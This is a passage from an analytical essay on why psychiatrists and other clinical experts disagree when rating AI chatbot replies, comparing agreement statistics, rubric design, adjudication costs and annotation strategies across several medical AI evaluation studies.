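Averages are also a poor guide for developers. Adding C's reminder would raise the average for boundaries, but B might find the new version colder. A model trained on the averages would learn a mixture of the three approaches that none of the psychiatrists had chosen. Averaging makes the scores more repeatable, raising the intraclass correlation to between 0.22 and 0.56, but three psychiatrists with a different mix of views could still produce a different average.

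### How much of the disagreement is principle

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement comes from coherent clinical philosophies and that better calibration wouldn't remove it. The ratings support the first conclusion better than the second.

Only one psychiatrist held each outlook, so the outlook can't be separated from that person's habits. The interviews came after the ratings, and people can find a coherent reason for a score they might not give again a month later. No psychiatrist rated the same reply twice, so nobody knows how consistent each one was. By comparison, software maintainers rejected about a third of the changes their own projects had already merged. Jafari and colleagues accept that three people can't represent psychiatry, and present the study as proof that such disagreement can occur.

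The paper's account of C also conflicts with its printed rubric, in which a high score for harm means less harm. By that rubric, C considered the replies safer than the other two psychiatrists did. The paper takes C's high scores as a sign that C saw more danger, which would fit C's strictness elsewhere. But if C read the scale backwards, those scores are mistakes and don't reflect C's philosophy.

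The rubric may have caused part of the dispute over boundaries. Its description of a 2 combines two faults, giving no disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment. A reply that has no disclaimer but sensibly recommends a doctor fits only half of that description. It doesn't fit a 4 either, because a 4 requires a clear statement of the AI's role. C looked for that statement, while A looked at whether the reply overstepped. They do disagree about what a chatbot should do for its users, but a rubric with two separate questions might have shown that they agreed about what the reply contained.

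The psychiatrists also had to judge single messages, whereas in a clinic they would know the patient's history and could ask questions. B pointed out that each rater has to imagine the person receiving the reply, and may imagine someone different. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the doctors who graded HealthBench answers disagreed more when context was missing. But a chatbot often has only one message too. Showing raters a longer history might help them agree, but it wouldn't settle how the chatbot should answer when it lacks that history.

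Koo and Li warn that a low intraclass correlation can also mean that the replies were too similar. In the earlier example, the variation between replies was 0.2 and the coefficient was 0.29. If the researchers had included some terrible replies and raised that variation to 1.0, the coefficient would have been 1.0/1.5, or 0.67, with the same raters making the same errors. *Evaluating Scaffolding-Oriented Multi-Agent Large Language Model System for Clinical Interview Training* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which experts judged that a simulated patient had kept to its script in at least 99.8% of messages, yet kappa was close to zero.

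This probably explains some of the low figures, since most of the averages are near 4, but it can't explain why A and C were 1.69 points apart on the same replies. Adding a few dozen deliberately bad replies would show whether the psychiatrists at least agree on what is dangerous, which matters more to a developer than whether they can rank decent ones.

### A panel that agreed less and one that agreed more

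Agreement between experts has been this low outside psychiatry too. Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, asked two experts to rate 21 AI-written analyses of how to predict which lung cancer patients will respond to immunotherapy. The intraclass correlation was −0.15. On a seven-point scale, the experts differed by 0.67 points on average, more than the 0.39-point improvement found when the AI was given a library of research skills. The 95% interval for the improvement ran from −0.04 to 0.90, so the study couldn't show that the skills helped. Nobody interviewed the experts about their reasons, and with two raters and so few analyses, the low correlation could be due to chance or to the analyses being similar in quality.

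Clinicians agreed much more in a study of suicide risk, the subject that had divided the psychiatrists. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety, with three clinicians rating each conversation. Alpha was 0.77, compared with 0.147 for all the psychiatrists' ratings together.

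These clinicians read conversations of up to 20 turns, so they had more context. The chatbots' behaviour also varied more, with about 31% of ratings in the best category and 24% in the most harmful one. The clinicians all worked for one company, Spring Health, and received feedback on their agreement after every 30 conversations.

The form they filled in probably mattered too. It had 30 items, many about specific acts, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts, and a fixed rule turned the items into a rating. The rule settled the dispute between A and C in advance, because it classed a failure to remind users that they were talking to an AI as less than ideal but unlikely to cause harm. Clinicians had to mark the omission that way even if they considered it serious.

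Even with a detailed form, all three clinicians gave the same rating in only 75% of cases. When two differed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

### Better instructions and adjudication

A developer whose experts disagree can first try clearer instructions. At $180 an hour, the highest platform median for medical work, another 90-minute session for three psychiatrists would cost $810. Having them rate all 360 replies again would cost about $16,200 if each reply takes five minutes.

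*OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), which tests AI advice on cancer treatment, reports a disagreement that instructions might fix. One oncologist matched the reference labels in all 50 cases and another in 34, for a kappa of 0.553. The second oncologist matched 19 of the 20 cases labelled "unsupported" but only one of the ten labelled "insufficient information". The study suggests that one may have applied the written definitions while the other followed preferred clinical practice. A few worked examples of "insufficient information" might help and would take little effort to try.

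Instructions obscure who made the decision. The Spring Health clinicians' agreement shows that they could apply a rule consistently, but it is weaker evidence that the rule is right. Jafari and colleagues worry that long calibration makes experts conform to the group. That concern is fair if the aim is to learn what psychiatrists think, but it matters less if a developer has openly chosen a policy and wants people to apply it. No study here gave experts the same replies with both vague and detailed instructions, so it is unclear how much of the higher agreement was due to the form.

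Adjudication works best when somebody has missed something, such as a faint fracture that another reader can point out. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, radiologists settled many disagreements about chest X-rays within two rounds of discussion. Discussion also brought two independent panels closer to agreement on most findings.

Adjudication is less convincing when there is no physical finding, such as a fracture, to settle the disagreement. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), some chatbot answers about medicine were adjudicated twice, and the adjudicators agreed so poorly that the study recommends treating their verdicts as one more view of the data. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, which compared 11 intensive-care experts, also doubts that there are "super experts" who are more reliable than everyone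 else.

The cost depends on how many cases are in dispute. A and C gave different scores in two thirds of their ratings, so a senior psychiatrist would have to review nearly every reply. At ten minutes per reply, the reviews would add $10,800.

The finished labels can also hide how weak some of the decisions were. In *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models*, two gum specialists settled five disputed cases by discussion and sent seven to a third, who saw written summaries instead of the full charts and X-rays. In *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance*, the researchers dropped questions that the senior haematologist couldn't answer. This is reasonable when no answer is available, but it makes the test easier than the real work.

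The two X-ray panels suggest a way to tell whether psychiatrists disagree by mistake or on principle. A developer could send the same 30 disputed replies to two separate pairs of psychiatrists for discussion. If both pairs reach the same verdicts, the original disagreement was probably an oversight or a misunderstanding. If the pairs reach different verdicts, more discussion is unlikely to help.

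### One person's decision or everyone's ratings

The cheapest remedy is to let one expert decide. hamel.dev's *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025) suggests a psychologist for a mental health chatbot. Having one psychiatrist rate the 360 replies would cost $5,400 instead of $16,200, and that psychiatrist would be clearly responsible for the standard. The article makes an exception for companies that work across several cultures, the situation C had in mind.

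Using a single expert hides how much the results depend on which expert is chosen. If a reply needs a 4 to pass on boundaries, about 64% of the replies pass under expert A's ratings and at most 8% under expert C's. In the intensive-care study, researchers trained a separate model on each expert's labels, and the models' average pairwise kappa on new patients was only 0.255.

Single labels can be adequate for the narrower purpose of ranking AI systems. In *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025) collected three medical students' labels on 2,800 answers to patients' questions. Kappa was between 0.159 and 0.347, yet ranking the 28 systems on whether they answered the patient's question gave nearly the same order with one label per answer as with all three. Some similarity was inevitable, because the single labels came from the same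 set. The similarity also depends on disagreements cancelling out over 100 cases per system. C's preference for explicit disclaimers wouldn't cancel out, and would favour whichever system added them.

Jafari and colleagues prefer to keep every expert's ratings, along with a statement the expert writes beforehand about the outlook behind them. This needs all three sets of labels, but no extra adjudication. Replies scored 3, 3, 4 and 5, 4, 1 have the same average, and only the separate scores show that one psychiatrist considers the second reply unacceptable. The developer can send such replies to a person for review, or make the chatbot more cautious in similar conversations.

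But a spread of three scores doesn't show why the raters disagreed or what the chatbot should do. A 1 may come from a principle or from a tired rater who misread the reply. Jafari and colleagues point to existing methods for training models on several viewpoints, but they didn't test whether a chatbot built that way helps people more. They also suggest giving more weight to experts whose outlook fits the setting. That could work for a crisis line, where the developer knows who is likely to be calling, but nobody can tell in advance whether a general chatbot's next user will be curious or in danger.

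### Separating facts from values

Many disputed ratings mix a question about what the reply contains with a question about what it ought to contain. For example, raters can check whether a reply states that an AI wrote it, but whether it must do so is a policy question that three psychiatrists can't settle by scoring replies.

Experts agree much more about facts. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians judged whether a chatbot had given in to a patient who pressed for something, and their kappa was 0.936. Yang and colleagues' experts reached 0.84 when they sorted medical students' remarks into eight kinds, such as asking about symptoms or expressing empathy. When the same experts scored whole interviews, a single expert's scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.58 to 0.66. Kappa and intraclass correlation aren't directly comparable, but the pattern fits the higher agreement at Spring Health.

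A program that then applied the policy to the facts would not judge as people do. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, had online workers label clothing, meals, dogs and forum comments, with 20 people per item. One group recorded whether an item had certain features, such as high sugar content in a school meal. Another group read a rule against those features and judged whether the item broke it. Applying the rule to the first group's answers produced more violations than the second group found, by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, because people were less likely to see a feature when it would count as an offence.

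The gap remained when the first group knew what kind of setting the items were for. These workers weren't experts and the rules were invented, so psychiatrists might behave differently. But the result is a warning that graders using a checklist can fail replies that an expert would excuse, such as one that leaves out the reminder about AI because the user has just mentioned it.

Asking separate questions therefore reduces adjudication only if someone also collects direct verdicts on a sample. Each factual question takes little time to answer, but there may be 30 of them, and somebody has to write the rule that turns the answers into a verdict. For boundaries, a developer could record whether each reply states that it comes from an AI, whether it recommends professional help and whether it oversteps into diagnosis. A and C would probably give the same answers, but the developer would still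 have to choose between their standards, and could publish that choice along with C's objection.
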